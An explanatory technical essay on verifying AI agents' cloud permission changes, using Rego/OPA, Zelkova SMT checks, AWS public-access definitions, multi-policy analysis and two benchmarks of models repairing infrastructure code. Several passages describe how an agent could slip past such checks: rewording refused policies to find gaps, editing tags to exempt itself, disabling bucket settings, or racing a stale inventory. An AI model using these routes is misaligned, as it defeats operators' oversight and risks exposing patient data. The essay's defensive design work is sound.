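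To get all these cases right, the rule would need to encode what each condition means and how conditions combine. It then makes more sense to translate the whole policy into logic and have an SMT solver search for a forbidden request.

A simpler remedy is to list what is permitted. AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-grantee-check* takes a list of principals, addresses and networks and reports any bucket policy that grants access to anyone else. A policy with unfamiliar wording is then more likely to be wrongly blocked than to cause a leak. This would suit the hospital's private folders, but not exports/, which has to be public.

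### Rules that need more than one resource

Checking the hospital's invariant requires both an access policy and the labels of the files it covers, whereas a rule such as "every disk is encrypted" can be checked using one disk's settings at a time. The Rego rule has the policy and the labels in its input, but it only checks a policy that the plan changes, so it doesn't detect when scans are copied into a folder that is already public.

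To catch the exposure in either order, the check has to give OPA the whole resulting state, and the rule has to examine every policy in it. Open Policy Agent suggests that users can supply Terraform's state file and live cloud data alongside the plan. A copy command has no Terraform plan, so the check would have to construct the resulting inventory itself.

Rules that span several resources are harder to enforce in Kubernetes because each request covers one object. Before Kubernetes creates, changes or deletes an object, it sends the request through a step called admission control. Gatekeeper is an add-on that runs OPA at this step. Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper* (2019) explains that a request is rejected if it breaks any rule. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises that outside programs called at this step use only the content of the request, which is enough to check that a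 field has an allowed value.

Some rules, such as one requiring a label to be unique across the cluster, are impossible to write without access to other objects, according to Open Policy Agent's *Replicating Data*. Gatekeeper therefore keeps a copy of the kinds of objects that an administrator selects, which rules can read as `data.inventory`. Virginia Tech's *OPA Gatekeeper*, a guide to the university's own installation, says that the installation copies only certain kinds and that users must edit the settings to add others. A rule that searches for a conflicting object of a kind that isn't copied will find none and pass, even if one exists.

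The documentation guarantees only that the selected objects will "eventually" reach the copy. Google Cloud's *Use the constraint template library* warns that the copy can become out of date on an overloaded server, and a rule that depends on it can then fail open and let violations through. In its example, someone creates several Ingresses, which direct web traffic for a hostname, so quickly that the check misses that they use the same hostname. An agent that sends many requests in a row could easily do this by accident. Two payments can both pass for the same reason, when each is checked against a total of zero.

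Delays can also cause false blocks. A rule may apply only to namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) with a certain label. If Google's tool hasn't yet received a namespace's details, it enforces the rule there whether or not the namespace has the label. Auditing the objects already in the cluster can find violations that got through, but only after they have taken effect.

### Absolute and comparative invariants

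Let V(s) be the set of violations in state s, for example the set of sensitive files that outsiders can read. An absolute invariant requires the resulting state s′ to have no violations, so V(s′) must be empty. A comparative invariant requires that the change add none:

V(s′) ⊆ V(s).

If two scans are already public, the absolute form blocks partial repairs as well as unrelated changes. A change that removes public access to one scan leaves the other public, so the resulting state still breaks the rule. The comparative form allows this repair because the set of violations shrinks.

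The induction still works, but its conclusion is weaker. If every change satisfies the comparative invariant, every later set of violations is contained in the first one. Once someone has closed an exposure, no checked change can reopen it. But the invariant doesn't require anyone to close an exposure, so a scan that was public on the first day can stay public for as long as the system runs.

Cloud providers sometimes allow this deliberately. Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* describes a rule that disables access to the serial port, a kind of remote console, on virtual machines. Machines that already have access when the rule is turned on keep it unless someone updates their metadata. This avoids breaking existing work, but it means the rule doesn't guarantee that no machine has serial-port access.

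Rego can subtract one set from another, so the comparison takes one line once the rules have listed the violations in both states:

```rego
new_violations := violations_after - violations_before
```

Deciding when two violations are the same is the difficult part. If the hospital records only "the bucket has a public scan", exposing a second scan adds no new violation to the set, and the check allows it. If it records each file's full name, renaming a public scan looks like a new exposure, and the check blocks a harmless change. Wrongly blocking a rename does much less harm than exposing another patient's scan, so full names are the better choice here.

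If an employee opens access to a folder by hand, the exposure is already part of the present state when the agent proposes its next change. A comparison with the present state would therefore treat the exposure as inherited and allow it. It is safer to compare with an approved list of known violations, B, and require V(s′) ⊆ B. Exposures that appear through drift are not in B, so they fail this check. People can remove entries from B as they repair the system.

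### Exceptions and their expiry

An approved list of known violations is in effect a list of exceptions. The hospital may want to add others, for instance to let a research partner download one sensitive file for a month.

Existing tools allow exceptions of different scope. In Google Cloud's tool for Kubernetes, an administrator can exclude whole namespaces from a rule or switch the rule to a dry-run mode that reports violations without blocking them. Google's organisation policies can exempt individual resources by tag. HashiCorp's mandatory policies stop a run, while its advisory policies only warn. HashiCorp says an agent without override permissions cannot bypass the mandatory ones.

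A broad exception removes protection from things nobody was thinking about when they approved it. Tags carry a different risk, because an agent that may edit tags could exempt its own work, much as it could remove the label "sensitive" from a scan. The exceptions should therefore be in a file that the agent can't change, and each entry should name one resource, one approver and an end date. In Rego, the date test could be:

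```rego
excused(file) if {
    some e in data.exceptions
    e.arn == file.arn
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

The engineer then adds the line "not excused(file)" to the main rule. After the end date, "excused" no longer holds and the rule reports the file again. If the end date is missing, Rego leaves the comparison undefined, so the exception never applies and the change is refused, which is the safer result in this case.

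The induction holds only if the invariant stays the same, and an expiring exception changes it. An acceptable state then becomes a violation although nobody has changed the system. The check runs only when someone proposes a change, so it won't close the partner's access. A scheduled audit has to find the expired exception, and someone has to act on it.

A purely comparative rule would not enforce the end date. The file is exposed both before and after the agent's next change, so the change adds no violation and passes. With an approved list, the expired entry is removed from B, and the check rejects further changes that leave the file exposed. The hospital would probably want to limit those rejections to changes in the same bucket, so that one forgotten date doesn't stop all work.

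### Tests on model-written infrastructure code

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested how well language models repair configurations that break security rules. The test used 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each chosen for a different rule in Checkov, a program that scans configuration files. A repair had to pass three gates:

- The repaired file can be parsed.
- Checkov no longer reports the original problem.
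- Checkov reports no rule that the original file didn't already break.

The last gate is a comparative invariant. Chauhan also measured the size of each edit, but didn't use it to pass or fail repairs.

Three models repaired every file under three conditions, for a total of 630 runs. A plain prompt asked for a fix without naming the broken rule. A structured prompt named the rule and the resource and required a JSON answer. In the feedback condition, the model started with the structured prompt and could try twice more after seeing which gates it had failed. The results for the 50 Terraform files were:

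| Model | Condition | Problem not fixed | New rule broken | Passed all gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| | Structured | 66% | 4% | 34% |
| | Feedback | 8% | 2% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| | Structured | 66% | 10% | 32% |
| | Feedback | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plain | 48% | 12% | 50% |
| | Structured | 58% | 0% | 42% |
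| | Feedback | 26% | 6% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair could be parsed, so a syntax check would have caught none of these failures. In one case, Sonnet had to encrypt a server's disk but instead turned off the server's public internet address. The edit looked like a security improvement but left the disk unencrypted. After feedback, Sonnet's second attempt was correct.

Models failed to fix the stated problem much more often than they caused new damage. This is partly because the plain prompt didn't tell the model which problem to fix. The structured prompt did, but its results were worse. Chauhan suggests that models made errors when putting a whole file into JSON, and that naming one resource led them to overlook others with the same fault.

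Feedback helped most in the public exposure category, where the share of successful repairs across the three models rose from 17% with the plain prompt to 94% with feedback, though the category had only six files. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models' repairs passed every time in all three conditions. Maverick's repairs passed 45% of the time with the plain prompt and every time with feedback.

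These figures measure agreement with Checkov, which both supplied the feedback and graded the result. A repair that satisfied a pattern without removing the danger would therefore count as a success. The files also came from Checkov's public test suite and are smaller and simpler than many production systems.

The comparative gate can also miss new damage, because it compares only the identifiers of broken rules in each file. If a file already contains one public bucket and the repair makes a second one public, the same identifier appears before and after, and the gate reports nothing new. The share of repairs that did new damage may therefore be higher than the table shows. The test for the original problem can miss correct repairs, as it did in two files where another resource broke the same rule.

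*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) evaluated models that write new Terraform configurations from a description. Each of the 186 tasks came with a Rego policy for the intended result. A configuration had to pass Terraform's validation, then produce a plan, then satisfy the policy in OPA.

In a single attempt without outside documentation, the models had these results:

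| Model | Reached the policy test | Failed the policy test | Passed everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 28 | 116 |

GPT-5.4 had the most policy failures because more of its configurations reached the policy test. Of the configurations that reached it, about 19% failed for each GPT model and 26% for Qwen. Counting only policy violations would therefore make GPT-5.4, the most capable model, look like the worst.

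Jouini then gave GPT-4o access to documentation and up to three retries with error messages. It passed 84% of the tasks, but 14 configurations still failed the policy test. When Jouini added the policy text to the prompt, 11 of these 14 passed. Their policies required specific names, such as a bucket labelled "example" in the Terraform code, that the task descriptions didn't mention.

The other three failures came from faulty policies, though they at first looked like limits of the model. Two policies contradicted themselves, and one read a value from the wrong place in the plan. The 11 refusals over names came from missing information, so none of the 14 failures was clearly the model's error. In a live system, those 11 refusals would have been false blocks.

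The result is mainly useful as a warning that the rules themselves can be wrong. Jouini had already corrected other policies in the benchmark, including some that failed valid configurations because a value was unknown until the change took effect. The result doesn't establish that models rarely break security rules, because the policies mostly tested whether a configuration matched its task, and a hidden naming convention is very different from a ban on public patient files.

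Both studies suggest that an agent completes more work if a refusal explains what went wrong. For the hospital, the Rego rule's message already names the policy and the exposed scan, which is enough for a well-behaved agent to choose another folder. Showing the agent the full rule might save a few attempts, but it would also reveal that the rule checks only for a bare "*". An agent that keeps rewording a refused policy could find this gap by trial and error even without seeing the rule, so repeated refusals for the same file should go to a person.

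## Proving that a change opens no public access

The hospital's Rego rule can miss a public grant because it compares text. Zelkova, an AWS program, instead translates the policy into a logical formula and gives it to SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. At the time, AWS services called it a few million to tens of millions of times a day.

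### From a policy to a formula

An AWS access policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies something, and it lists principals, actions, resources and, optionally, conditions. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement overrides the default, and a deny statement overrides every allow statement, whatever their order. So a policy grants a request exactly when at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. With allow statements A₁ to Aₘ and deny statements D₁ to Dₙ, the formula is

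Granted = (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each statement S is a smaller formula about the request's principal p, action a and resource r:

S = (p is a listed principal) ∧ (a is a listed action) ∧ (r is a listed resource) ∧ (every condition holds).

A typical condition, such as one on the network a request comes from, requires that the request include that detail and that its value be one of those listed.

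For the hospital's public grant, the formula requires that a is "s3:GetObject" and that r begins with "hospital-files/exports/", but it puts no constraint on p. Writing the principal as {"AWS": "*"} also leaves p unconstrained, so an agent can't hide the grant by switching to that wording.

### Comparing two policies

Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if Y grants every request that X grants, written X ⇒ Y ("X implies Y"). The solver tests this by looking for a counterexample, a request that X grants and Y does not (X ∧ ¬Y). When X is the new version of a policy and Y is the old one, X ⇒ Y is a comparative invariant.

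Backes and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in a folder called cs240/. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers.

```text
X = (a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
    ∨ (a = getObject ∧ p = tas ∧
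       (r = cs240/Exam.pdf ∨ r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y = (a = getObject ∧ r begins with cs240/)
    ∧ ¬(a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

X implies Y. X grants only reads inside cs240/, so every access it grants satisfies the first line of Y. The second line of Y excludes only students reading the answers, which X never grants.

Suppose X is what the university wants, and an agent proposes to replace it with Y. To test whether Y implies X, the solver looks for a request that Y grants and X doesn't. One such request is a teaching assistant reading another file in the folder, such as Class-Roster.pdf. A more serious one is a stranger reading Answer.pdf. Y's deny statement applies only to students, so anyone else can read the answers. A student who sends the request anonymously could presumably read them too.

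Policy Y is easy to approve by mistake because a rule that searches for a line protecting the answers would find one.

Administrators can also write a limit to use as the second policy in a comparison, in the policy language they already know. Suppose the university wants its files to be readable only from its own private network. The limit then has one statement that allows reads from that network and another that allows every other kind of action from anywhere. The second statement keeps other permissions, such as permission to upload a file, from counting as violations, so any counterexample must be a read from outside the network.

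A limit can also set the minimum access a policy must allow. If a required policy R lists the access that staff need, the solver can test whether R implies the new policy. Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, uses Zelkova in a similar way to confirm that customers have enabled the permissions it needs. This test would catch an agent's change that exposes nothing but locks doctors out of their patients' scans.

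### Wildcards and address ranges

In AWS policies, "*" stands for any number of characters. Zelkova translates most patterns into tests of whether a string begins with, ends with or contains some text. For example, it translates "cs2*/Exam*" into "begins with cs2 and contains /Exam".

The translation must account for pieces that can overlap. The string "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match "ab*bc", which requires two separate b's. Zelkova therefore adds the constraint that the string is not "abc".

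These tests also don't check the order of the middle pieces. For "a*b*c*d", they would accept "acbd", where b and c are out of order. Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns, when a pattern has more than two "*" wildcards or contains "?", which matches exactly one character.

Conditions on internet addresses become arithmetic on bits. An ordinary (IPv4) address is a 32-bit number, and the range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address with the same first 24 bits. Zelkova sets the other bits to zero with a mask and compares the result with the start of the range:

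```text
11.22.33.0/24:  (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
11.22.0.0/16:   (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000
```

Without trying any addresses, the solver can establish that every address that passes the first test also passes the second. So an agent adds no access by narrowing a grant from the second range to the first, but it does by doing the reverse.

### The worst case and the usual case

With wildcards, the comparison problem is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves every case quickly.

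Most real policies are much easier to check because complicated patterns are rare. Backes and colleagues measured one million randomly chosen questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to translate the policies. Zelkova runs three solvers at once, including an in-house extension for regular expressions, and takes the first answer. The extension was the fastest on only 525 of a million questions where a matching request existed, and on none of a million questions where no such request existed. But the other two solvers sometimes never finish. Both failed to determine whether any string matches the regular expression "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b".

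Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate. The check must then refuse the change, as it does when a plan leaves a policy unknown. The 160-millisecond figure comes from policies that people wrote for ordinary purposes, and an agent's repeated attempts might produce policies that are harder to analyze.

### What counts as public

A solver can't test for public access until someone has defined "public" precisely. The definition "anyone can read this" is too narrow, because it misses a policy that admits only requests from private networks whose identifiers match "vpc-*". Every private network on AWS has such an identifier, and any customer can create such a network.

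AWS checks whether a policy gives access to anyone outside a set of trusted entities. According to AWS, it infers this set from the policy itself rather than asking the customer for a list. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that its storage service, S3, first assumes that a bucket policy is public. S3 treats the policy as non-public only if it restricts access to fixed values of certain details, such as a particular account, role or private network. For example, a policy that restricts access to private networks matching "vpc-*" is public because that value contains a wildcard, but replacing it with "vpc-91237329" makes the policy non-public.

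In *Block Public Access*, Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) say a policy has "Trust Safety" if it admits only trusted principals. S3 would have to verify this property for millions of requests per second, which is too many for a solver. Their method first removes the trusted access from the policy, leaving a much smaller "residual policy" that contains only untrusted access. The text of the residual policy is usually enough to establish that the original policy is safe, so the solver doesn't have to run.

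Internet addresses need separate treatment because a policy that lists enough ranges admits the whole internet, even though one address seems like a trusted entity. Limiting the number of ranges wouldn't work, because a single company may own a block of 16,777,216 (2²⁴) addresses. Such a block is a "/8" range, in which only the first eight bits are fixed. In *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) remove the other trusted access, then treat a policy as public if it admits requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses, the size of such a block.

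In their example, a bucket policy has four statements:

- Allow anyone from one particular account, from a certain address range.
- Allow users named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses beginning with 14 or 15.
- Allow users named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers those beginning with 20 or 21.
- Deny everyone from 14.0.0.0/8, which covers those beginning with 14.

The first statement names an account. AWS assigns account numbers, so the account counts as trusted and the statement is removed from consideration. The usernames Alice and Bob don't count as trusted, because AWS doesn't assign them.

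Solvers are poor at counting, and nobody wants to test millions of addresses one at a time. But the policy treats all addresses beginning with 15 alike, so testing one of them settles the matter for the whole group. The remaining statements divide the relevant addresses into three such groups. Let φ(x) be true if the policy grants some request from address x. The policy is public if

(2²⁴ if φ(14.0.0.0), else 0) + (2²⁴ if φ(15.0.0.0), else 0) + (2²⁵ if φ(20.0.0.0), else 0) > 2²⁴.

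The deny statement makes the first term zero. The other two add up to about 50 million addresses, so the policy is public. Some solvers can't combine this addition with tests on strings, so D'Antoni and colleagues work out in advance which combinations of groups exceed the threshold. Here the first two groups together exceed it, as does the third alone, so the formula becomes (φ(14.0.0.0) ∧ φ(15.0.0.0)) ∨ φ(20.0.0.0). Their method took less than three seconds on 99.999% of 700,000 policies with address conditions.

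The threshold is a convention, and "not public" in this sense is weaker than the hospital's invariant. A policy passes even if it lets anonymous users at 16 million IP addresses read the scans, or grants access to one fixed account, whoever owns it. Inferring trust from the policy makes sense when the customer writes the policy, but it is a serious weakness when an agent does. If an attacker tricks the agent into sharing the scans with the attacker's own account, AWS does not consider the policy public because it names a fixed principal. To catch this, the check needs a list of permitted principals that the agent didn't write.

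### Blocking public policies at the source

S3 can use this definition to run its own resulting-state check. When the BlockPublicPolicy setting is on, S3 rejects any new bucket policy that would allow public access. AWS recommends turning the setting on for the whole account, because if it is on only for the bucket, someone allowed to edit the bucket's policy could give themselves permission to change the setting and then turn it off.

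The setting doesn't affect existing policies. A related setting, RestrictPublicBuckets, lets only certain AWS services and authorised users in the owner's account access a bucket that has a public policy. It leaves the policy text unchanged, so an agent could make the bucket public again by turning the setting off, without editing a policy. The hospital's system state therefore has to include these settings as well as the policies.

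AWS doesn't offer the settings for individual files, so the hospital can't block public access to its scans this way while exports/ stays public in the same bucket. It could put the brochures in their own bucket and block public access to the original one, but neither setting would prevent an agent from copying a scan into the brochure bucket.

### Three checks before deployment

AWS also lets customers run Zelkova on a policy before they put it into effect. These checks accept identity policies, which are attached to a user or role and list what it may do, and resource policies, which are attached to a resource, such as a bucket, and list who may use it.

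| Check | Input | What PASS means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CheckNoNewAccess | An existing policy, a new policy and their type | The new policy allows no access beyond the existing one |
| CheckAccessNotGranted | A policy, its type, and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy allows none of the listed access |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | A resource policy and the type of resource | The policy doesn't allow public access to that type of resource |

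All three checks return PASS or FAIL, a message, and reasons that identify a statement in the policy. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own names. The new version lists the same two actions but omits the tag condition, so CheckNoNewAccess fails it. The same article uses CheckAccessNotGranted to catch a policy that would let its holder switch off AWS's activity log.

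FAIL is less definite than PASS. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* says FAIL means the updated policy "might" allow new access. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the checks return FAIL in the rare cases they can't decide. At worst, an undecided case therefore blocks a change that should have been allowed.

The answer doesn't include a counterexample request. Backes and colleagues listed adding one as future work in 2018, but the documented responses still identify only the statement at fault. If more than one statement is at fault, AWS reports them one at a time, so an agent may need several rounds to repair a policy. AWS charges for each check for new access.

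The checks also use only the policies they receive. They can't determine whether an account belongs to the customer's organisation, so they can't properly compare conditions that depend on membership. CheckNoPublicAccess covers 26 resource types and, according to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*, returns an error for any other. A program that calls it has to treat this error as a refusal too. A PASS applies only to the submitted policy, but a principal's access may depend on several policies.

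### The hospital's invariant as a reference policy

Of the three checks, CheckNoNewAccess suits the hospital best. CheckNoPublicAccess would fail the bucket's policy even if exports/ held only brochures. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* describes a test for access to listed files, but the test doesn't take the requester as an input, so it would fail a policy that lets staff read the scans.

The "existing policy" in CheckNoNewAccess doesn't have to be one that was ever in force. AWS publishes sample reference policies, which set an upper limit on what a new policy may allow. For identity policies, its usual recipe is to allow everything and then deny the access that should make the check fail. For resource policies, one instead lists the permitted access. The hospital's reference policy, in simplified form, could be:

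```text
allow  staff   any action    on any file
allow  anyone  any action    on any file except:
               scans/*
```

The agent's bucket policy lets staff read and write everything and lets anyone read exports/\*. Both grants are within the reference policy, so the check passes. If the agent changed exports/\* to \*, the public could read scans/, and the check would fail.

The copy into exports/ changes no policy, so the hospital also has to run the check before each copy. If the hospital's inventory lists the file as sensitive, a program adds the name the copy will have, say exports/scan-17, to the reference policy's exceptions. The program then compares the current bucket policy with the updated reference policy. The bucket policy lets anyone read exports/scan-17 and the reference policy doesn't, so the check fails and the program refuses the copy.

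This reference policy tests only the invariant, so a bucket policy that let strangers upload or delete brochures would pass. The hospital could prevent this by replacing "any action" in the second line of the reference policy with "read".

A reference policy can also be too strict. AWS gives the example of one that allows everything except S3 actions on a sensitive bucket. Some S3 actions, such as listing all of an account's buckets, don't apply to any particular bucket. The check doesn't account for this, and AWS warns that such a reference policy produces false alarms. The hospital should test its reference policy on policies already in use before letting it block an agent's work.

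### A company-specific rule at Stedi

Stedi, a company that stores and processes data for its customers, has a rule that its employees and accounts can never access that data. It built its own solver-based check for this rule, which no general definition of "public" covers. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the system, which uses Z3, one of the solvers in Zelkova.

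The system uses two tests to compare the access of interest, p₁, with the access a role permits, p₂. The first test returns true if no request satisfies p₁ ∧ ¬p₂, which means the role permits everything in p₁. The second returns true if no request satisfies p₁ ∧ p₂, which means the role permits nothing in p₁. The system labels the role "allowed" if only the first test returns true, "prohibited" if only the second does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

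In one test, Jeon and colleagues looked for roles outside the customer's control that could both read and write stored files. They expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. They found the three, plus an inconclusive role that could read files but not write them.

They conclude that the system lacked the evidence for a definite answer in this case, but "inconclusive" seems like the wrong word, because the solver had established that the role permitted part of the access in question. If the rule is that Stedi can never read customer data, a single permitted read breaks it, so only the second test matters. A program that blocked "allowed" roles and let "inconclusive" ones through would not have blocked this role.

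Stedi's checker was slower than Zelkova, although the two were measured on different kinds of policies. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds. Jeon and colleagues had also seen cases that took a minute or longer, and found that wildcards slowed the checks.

The checker did not handle resource policies, so it couldn't have detected the hospital's public folder. It also left out conditions. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement overstates access and at worst causes a false alarm, but ignoring one on a deny statement is more dangerous because it can hide real access. If a policy denies access only from outside the office, a checker that ignores the condition assumes the denial applies everywhere and may wrongly conclude that nobody has access. A company that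 builds its own checker should reject any deny statement it can't translate fully.

### Whether a proof is necessary

Kaushik (2022), who had built a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper, argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space" in *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec. Kaushik also argued that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that broad specifications are hard to write by comparing the permissiveness of two policies. Kaushik still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, with realistic expectations of their value.

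AWS's own engineering partly supports the objection. Bouchet and colleagues found that the common case can be decided from the policy text alone. If every policy in a company follows one of five approved templates, an ordinary program can recognise the templates and reject everything else, so a solver adds little.

The case for a solver rests on policies that look safe to a pattern rule but aren't. One of these, from Backes and colleagues, concerns a message queue that should accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". The first version of its policy lets anyone send a message on the condition that the source equals mytopic. The second version has the same condition with the prefix "ForAllValues". A rule that looks for a condition on the source finds it in both. The formulas differ, however:

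```text
Without the prefix:  source is present ∧ source = mytopic
With the prefix:     source is present ⇒ source = mytopic
```

The second formula is true whenever the request has no source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly reports that the second policy allows public access and the first does not.

A pattern rule can also miss public access that is split across address ranges. A rule that rejects any range broader than /8 accepts a policy with 200 separate /8 ranges, which together cover most of the internet. To catch this, the rule has to count each allowed address once and leave out those that deny statements block.

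Interactions between statements also cause false blocks. In an example from *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, one statement allows requests from two private networks, and another denies requests from one of them unless they come from a particular organisation. The effect of the allow statement depends on every deny statement that overlaps with it. A rule that ignores deny statements is safe, but it blocks policies whose deny statements do restrict access. A rule that counts a deny statement as preventing public access can make the same mistake as a reader of the exam policy.

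An engineer can add a line to the pattern rule for each of these cases once someone notices it. This may well be enough for people who write ordinary policies and have no reason to evade the rule, and for them Kaushik's objection seems largely right. The objection is less convincing for an agent that keeps rewording a refused policy, because the agent will tend to find the gaps.

Solvers, like pattern rules, check only what their specification covers. A solver can prove that the bucket isn't public by AWS's definition even though the policy shares every scan with a stranger's account. Gacek explains in *Access Control Verification for Everyone* that AWS tries to reduce the work of writing specifications by finding what a policy allows and asking the customer which parts they intended.

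## Finding new access and new paths to administrator rights

Zelkova examines one policy at a time, but AWS often evaluates several for a single request. These include identity policies, resource policies, and policies that set upper limits for a role, an account or a whole organisation. A change to any of these can open access even if the changed policy looks harmless by itself.

### One request, several policies

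Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give an example with two accounts. A role called Ace in account 111 asks to read a file in a bucket called Photo, which belongs to account 222. The outcome depends on two policies:

| Case | Ace's identity policy | Photo's bucket policy | AWS's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Allows account 111 | Refused |
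| B | Allows reading Photo | None | Refused |
| C | Allows reading Photo | Allows account 111 | Granted |

A check that uses Zelkova to analyze each policy separately gets the same two results in cases B and C. The identity policy allows Ace's request, and the bucket policy doesn't, because it is either missing or names "111" rather than "111/Ace". But AWS refuses the request in B and grants it in C, so no rule for combining the two results can be right in both cases. For example, a check that requires both policies to allow the request misses the access in case C.

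The separate answers leave out delegation. The owner of Photo names account 111, which lets that account's administrator decide which of its roles may read the files. The administrator then gives Ace access through the identity policy. The owner of Photo doesn't need to know which roles exist in account 111.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that represents delegation by asking Zelkova about the bucket policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with account 111. If I is the identity policy and B is the bucket policy, then

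Granted(Ace) = I(Ace) ∧ (B(Ace) ∨ B(111)),

as long as neither policy explicitly denies any of these requests. In case B, both B(Ace) and B(111) are false. In case C, B(111) is true, so the formula correctly predicts access. The tool uses other formulas for other kinds of principal, some of which receive access through longer chains of delegation.

Under the formula, a change in either account can also open the access. If the hospital's bucket policy already names a research partner's account, the partner can give one of its own roles access without changing anything in the hospital's account. The hospital's check can't read the partner's policies, so it should assume that every role in the partner's account has the access that the bucket policy gives the account.

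How policies combine depends on the service. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which describes an open-source tool for mapping access on AWS, explains that within one account, either an identity policy or a bucket policy can be enough to allow access to a bucket. Across accounts, both must allow it. Taking on a role requires permission on both sides even within one account, and encryption keys follow a separate three-layer procedure.

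Some policies limit access without granting any. A permissions boundary, for example, sets an upper limit on what a role's identity policies can grant. SpecterOps describes a deployment role whose identity policy would let it run code with an administrator's rights, but the role's boundary leaves out one of the necessary permissions. If an agent added that permission to the boundary, the old grant would take effect, and a check that looked only for new grants would miss the new access.

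### Comparing the model with the real engine

A model of AWS's rules is useful only if it matches how AWS behaves. Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, compared three programs: their model, the engine that decides real requests, and a simple program they wrote from the public documentation.

The researchers generated about 1,500 cases that covered the possible combinations of policy types and whether each policy allowed the request, explicitly denied it or did neither. They didn't generate policies at random because most would have been meaningless. The model's results matched the engine's in every case. The program based on the documentation got two unusual situations wrong, one of which involved permissions boundaries and NotPrincipal, an element that applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. AWS has since changed the documentation, but anyone who had built a checker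 from the earlier version would probably have reproduced these errors.

The test covers how policies combine, but interpreting each policy still relies on Zelkova. The test is also not a proof, and it needs repeating whenever AWS changes the engine.

On a million randomly chosen requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% of responses took at most 349 milliseconds. That is fast enough to run the analyser before a permission change. One of Amazon's security tools previously used its own hand-written combinations of Zelkova calls. On 3,819 of that tool's requests, the new analyser gave the same answers but took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The tool still switched to the analyser, partly because of the comparison with the real engine.

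### Forbidden access and needed access

Amazon also uses the analyser on proposed changes to service control policies, which limit what principals in all or part of an organisation may do. A single edit can affect thousands of roles. Before applying an edit, an internal tool sends the analyser the proposed policies and the principals' identity policies to test whether the edit would permit new access that should never be allowed or remove access that applications need.

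One can write both tests as a rule on the resulting state. Let G(s) be the set of requests that AWS grants in state s, F the requests that nobody should gain, and N the requests that must keep working. A change from s to s′ passes if

(G(s′) \ G(s)) ∩ F = ∅ and N ⊆ G(s′),

where "\" removes from one set everything that is in the other. Nobody has to list these requests one by one. The solver looks for a counterexample, which is either a request in F that the change newly allows or a request in N that the resulting state refuses.

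Suppose a service control policy stops the hospital's research account from reading patient files, but an old identity policy in that account would still allow it. An agent relaxes the service control policy so that researchers can use a new database. If the edit is too broad, the old identity policy will again give access to patient files, and the test on F will detect this.

The test on N catches the opposite mistake, such as an edit that removes access from the role the emergency department uses to open scans. Without this test, even a change that denied everyone all access would pass.

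Writing N may be harder. An operator could start from a log of recent requests, but three months of logs would omit a yearly audit or an emergency account that nobody has needed yet. Someone would have to add these by hand. If some needed access is already missing, it is more practical to use the comparative version N ∩ G(s) ⊆ G(s′), which forbids only new losses.

AWS customers have some of these abilities. According to AWS, its internal access findings feature evaluates identity, resource and organisation-wide policies together to list everyone in an organisation who can reach selected resources. It reports on policies already in force. CheckNoNewAccess and the other checks that customers can run before deployment don't combine policies in this way, so they can't show whether Ace has access.

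### Chains of principals

Principals can act through one another, so even a correct answer about one request doesn't show everything a principal can eventually do. For example, a role may be able to take on a second role, which can take on a third. *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* describes a tool that represents these relationships as a graph whose nodes are users and roles. An edge from u to v means that u can gain access to v. The tool marks a node as an administrator if that user or role can effectively perform any operation on any resource.

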